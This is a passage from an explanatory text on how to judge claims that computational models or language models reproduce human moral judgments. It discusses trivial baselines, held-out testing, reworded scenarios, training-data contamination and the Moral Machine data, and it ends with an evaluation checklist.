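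Coin flipping is also too weak an opponent. Dehghani and colleagues say that in all eight scenarios people chose the option with the smaller total utility. A program with the single rule "choose the option with the lower utility" would therefore also score 8 out of 8. It would be absurd as a theory of moral judgment, since it predicts that people would let five strangers die even when saving them cost nothing. (In another paper, Dehghani and colleagues describe the paired options in Waldmann and Dieterich's stories as having equal utility. In that case, the rule gives no answer to those four and gets the other four right.)

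The even simpler rule of never acting beats MoralDM on the 12 scenarios. Blass and Forbus noted that the right answer to all of them was to do nothing, so a program that followed this rule would score 12 out of 12. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested tended to answer "no". A model with this tendency would also do well when the scenario ends with a question such as "Would you send the convoy to the second camp?"

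The utilitarian baseline scores 0 out of 8 only because the researchers chose cases in which people depart from it. A fair test would also include dilemmas in which people's judgments match the baseline, such as the switch case. With eight cases of each kind, the baseline and the lower-utility rule would both score 8 out of 16, and MoralDM would need at least 12 to reliably beat chance.

Mixing in such cases would still leave the reason for a refusal unclear. Someone who refuses to divert the convoy may be following a rule, or may just prefer not to act. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes a statistical model by Gawronski and colleagues, the CNI model, that estimates people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to norms and their general preference for inaction separately. Other researchers have since criticised the model, but the problem it addresses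 is real. A modeller could separate these tendencies by writing four versions of the convoy story, which vary who was promised the food and whether diverting it saves more people than it kills:

| Food promised to | Diverting the convoy | Best total outcome | Keep the promise | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camp | Saves more than it kills | Divert | Don't divert | Don't divert |
| First camp | Kills more than it saves | Don't divert | Don't divert | Don't divert |
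| Second camp | Saves more than it kills | Divert | Divert | Don't divert |
| Second camp | Kills more than it saves | Don't divert | Divert | Don't divert |

Any two of these rules disagree about two of the four versions, so none of them can pass for another.

For their fishing experiments, Levine and colleagues wrote rival theories as formulas and chose cases in which the theories' predictions differ. One rival to universalization is a pessimistic model in which people assume that everyone interested in the new hook will end up using it. Like universalization, it predicts that judgments depend on how many people are interested, but it predicts objections only when that number is near the point where harm begins. Below that point one more user does no damage, and far above it the fish will die out anyway. Universalization predicts that acceptance falls at that point and stays low. Most participants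 rejected John's choice when everyone else was interested too, far past the threshold, which counts against the pessimistic model.

### New people, new dilemmas and new cultures

A held-out test is stricter when the model's builders hold out whole people or whole kinds of dilemma, not just individual answers. Kim and colleagues held out only some of each person's answers. Agrawal and colleagues held out a random fifth of the choices in their data, so the same kinds of dilemma appeared in both the training and test data.

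*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared neural networks with the hierarchical Bayesian model on simulated Moral Machine users instead of real participants. The networks did better when the Bayesian model's assumptions did not match the simulated population. This shows that wrong assumptions reduce accuracy, but finding out which assumptions are wrong requires data from real people.

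To test a model on new dilemmas, the modeller should hold out whole families of stories. A random split might put a story about a bomb on a patio in the training data and a nearly identical one in the test data. The modeller also has to keep the human answers from the model during the test. In MoralDM's first test, Dehghani and colleagues added a decision to the program's memory only if it matched the participants' answer. This did no harm because every decision matched, but in a longer test it would give the program information about the human answers.

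Good results on one set of dilemmas may not carry over to another. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology studies with four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and found that the models' agreement with people varied between experiments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully curated scenarios. These scenarios usually state the relevant facts, which people often aren't given in real situations.

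To test a model on new cultures, the modeller can fit it to every country except one and then predict that country's answers. MoralDM's Iranian results don't meet this standard because Dehghani wrote the rule about sacrifice after seeing the survey.

Dillion and colleagues tested language models on survey questions about family and gender roles from 32 countries. Across all question-country pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual average answers was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1's predictions were among its most accurate for the United States and among its least accurate for Japan.

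These correlations overstate how well the models captured differences between countries. A model could make the same predictions for every country and still score well if it predicted which statements people everywhere tend to agree with. A better test would compare the predicted differences between countries with the real ones, one question at a time. Predicting individuals was harder still. When Llama received a participant's age, sex, religion and other details, its answers correlated with that person's at only 0.28.

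### Language models as stand-ins for participants

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. The scenarios came from published psychology studies and ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. The result suggested that language models might replace human participants in some studies, such as pilots of new material.

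In a 2025 paper, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings of 60 situations by GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with the average ratings of 940 people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. High correlations can hide such differences, as in the example where ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7 correlate perfectly with averages of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The count of 52 does not show how large the differences were, since a sample of 940 people can reveal quite small ones.

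Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 paper and altered a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions, including Centaur, the model trained on choices from psychology experiments.

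| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The changes in wording affected people's ratings much more than the models'. Centaur did about as well as Llama, the model it was built from, so the extra training on psychology experiments made little difference here.

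The correlations of 0.99 for the original scenarios are also less impressive than they look, because a model can reach them just by sorting acts into good and bad. People's average ratings fall into two tight groups, with 16 good acts between 2.4 and 3.4 and 14 bad acts between −3.5 and −2.0. A rule that gives every good act a 3 and every bad act a −3 also correlates with these ratings at 0.99. The rule's average error is 0.33 points, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4o mini, which gave 29 of the 30 acts a more extreme rating than people did. The rule has an unfair advantage, though, because the choice of 3 comes from looking at the human ratings.

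On the reworded scenarios, GPT-4o mini's average error rises to 2.78, so the narrower spread of people's ratings doesn't fully explain the lower correlation there.

Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded scenarios make no sense. In one, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and in another, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People are unlikely to have stable moral judgments about such things. Schröder and colleagues had warned both participants and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that these were not errors, but the warning doesn't make the confusing scenarios any clearer.

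However, several reworded scenarios are perfectly clear, and GPT-4o mini failed on those too:

| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
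| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

In all four, people's average rating changed sign and the model's did not. Confusion about absurd stories can't explain this.

Dillion and colleagues also ran their own test, using 72 of the scenarios from the 2023 paper and a new version of each that changed how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was or what the agent intended. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios. The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new versions, though their absolute errors were not reliably larger on the new versions.

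GPT-4o mini took part in both studies, so newer models can't fully explain the better results. The new versions changed the wording as well as the meaning, whereas Schröder and colleagues kept the wording nearly constant. The two results are compatible, because a model that relies too much on familiar phrases could do well on the new versions and still rate "rightfully convicted" like "wrongfully convicted". Testing current models on pairs that are clear to people and differ by only a word or two would show whether the problem remains.

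Schröder and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, citing a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible method can learn, from observations alone, to respond as people do to every possible input. If the proof applies to language models, they must respond differently from people to some inputs, but it does not establish how many, or whether those inputs matter to psychologists.

### Test items in the training data

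The test may be in a language model's training data. Schröder and colleagues argue that the scenarios from the 2023 paper use wording that is common in training data, and some of the published studies may be in it too. A high score could then come from recalling a text and its discussion rather than from a general ability to predict judgments.

Testing models on new scenarios is the best protection against memorisation. The lower correlations on Dillion and colleagues' new versions could mean that the models had partly memorised the originals, or that the new versions were harder. New scenarios on which people agree as closely as they did on the originals would help to separate these explanations.

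Researchers can also test a model against human data published after its training ended. Dillion and colleagues tested two models on the family survey, whose results came out on August 22, 2025, after both models' training cutoffs. The models therefore could not have copied from the new dataset, although they may have learned from older surveys with similar questions.

### Too little variety in the answers

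Language models can also give the same rating to acts that people judge differently. In Grizzard's study, one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an average over many people can take far more values than one rating, and a single participant answering in whole numbers would also repeat scores often. But when a model gives two acts the same score, its scores don't predict which one people will judge more harshly.

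Repeating a prompt usually doesn't produce human levels of disagreement either. One of Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios describes executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops. GPT-4o mini rated it −4 in all ten runs, whereas people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.37, a large spread on a scale from −4 to 4.

Dillion and colleagues found that it generally works better to ask the model about the spread directly. They compared 500 repetitions of the same question with prompts that requested the share of people who would choose each rating, or the mean and standard deviation of their ratings. One way to score the results is the total variation distance, where p and q are the human and predicted shares for each rating:

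distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

If people split 63 to 37 on the convoy and the model predicts 90 to 10, the distance is 0.27. On this measure and two others, the direct questions generally did better than repetition.

The best prompt depended on the model. GPT-5 could estimate the shares well, but GPT-3.5 did better when asked for the mean and standard deviation. Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Because the scenarios a method answers may be the easy ones, Dillion and colleagues repeated the comparison on scenarios that every method had answered. The pattern was largely the same. The models were fairly good at predicting how much people would disagree, but their confidence in their own ratings predicted their errors poorly.

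### Finding the missing factors

A low score shows that a model is missing something but doesn't identify what. Researchers usually examine the model's largest errors to find out, but in a very large dataset those errors often come from faults in the data.

Agrawal and colleagues studied the Moral Machine dilemmas that set one group of pedestrians against another. They began with a simple model that has a value for each type of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its largest error was on a dilemma in which a car is heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The model predicted that 11.5% of users would let the car kill the people, but 99.4% of the 649 users apparently did. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%. Agrawal and colleagues call the 99.4% figure noise, but chance alone could hardly have produced it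 with 649 answers, so a recording fault or repeated submissions seem more likely. In either case, adding a factor to explain it would make the model worse.

Suppose that f is the true share of people who choose an option, g is the simple model's prediction, and y is the share in the data, which equals f plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared error then has two parts:

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

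Only the gap between f and g can reveal a missing factor, but f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same choices and used its predictions in place of f. The network learns from many similar dilemmas, so one strange result affects it less. For the dilemma with the four people, it predicted 16.8%, close to the simple model's prediction, which suggests that the simple model wasn't missing a factor there.

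The predictions of the network and the simple model differed most in dilemmas where a person is crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal is crossing legally in the other lane. In one such dilemma, the simple model predicted that about 70% of users would let the person die. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a preference for humans whenever a dilemma sets them against animals, then repeated the comparison to find more factors.

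| Model | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, with six contrasts such as human against animal and young against old | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds of added factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma (not held out) | 80.4% |

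The final model is as accurate as the network, but people can read its factors and weights. The bottom row estimates the noise ceiling. This estimate is probably too high because it uses the same answers to find the majority and to score it, so the model is probably closer to the real ceiling than the 3.6-point gap suggests.

Searching through errors can turn up accidental patterns, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the new factors in preregistered experiments. In the first, participants chose between a person and a dog, and they saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than other people. The second tested the prediction that participants would be less forgiving of children who crossed illegally if an adult was with them, and three of the four predicted differences appeared. The third tested what people assume when there is no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a man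 instead of a woman, or for a large person instead of an athlete, participants treated that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. All four predicted differences appeared.

This method needs a lot of data. With small samples, the network predicted choices worse than the simple model, so its disagreements with that model would have been misleading. A network trained on MoralDM's 12 scenarios would be useless for this purpose. The method also can't detect a factor that doesn't vary in the data. The Moral Machine never varies personal force, so no network trained on it could show that personal force matters.

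### A checklist for judging a claimed fit

- **Measure:** Does the score reflect only the majority's answer, or also the size of the errors and the spread of people's answers? If the paper reports only a correlation, look for the average error.
- **Trivial rules:** How would "always do nothing", "always say no" or "rate every good act 3 and every bad act −3" score on the same cases?
- **Baseline:** Do the cases include some where people follow the utilitarian baseline and some where they don't?
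- **Ceiling:** How well does one half of the participants predict the other half?
- **Held-out data:** Did the builders hold out answers, people, whole families of dilemmas or whole cultures? Did they choose any threshold or rule after seeing the test answers?
- **Encoding:** Who translated the dilemmas for the model, and did they know how people had answered?
- **Training data:** Could a language model have seen the scenarios or the results? How does it do on newly written ones?
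- **Small changes:** When a word or two changes the meaning of a clear scenario, does the model's answer move as far as people's, and in the same direction?
- **Missing answers:** How many cases did the model fail to answer, and did the researchers leave them out of the score?
- **Culture:** Does the model predict each country better than the average of all the other countries does?
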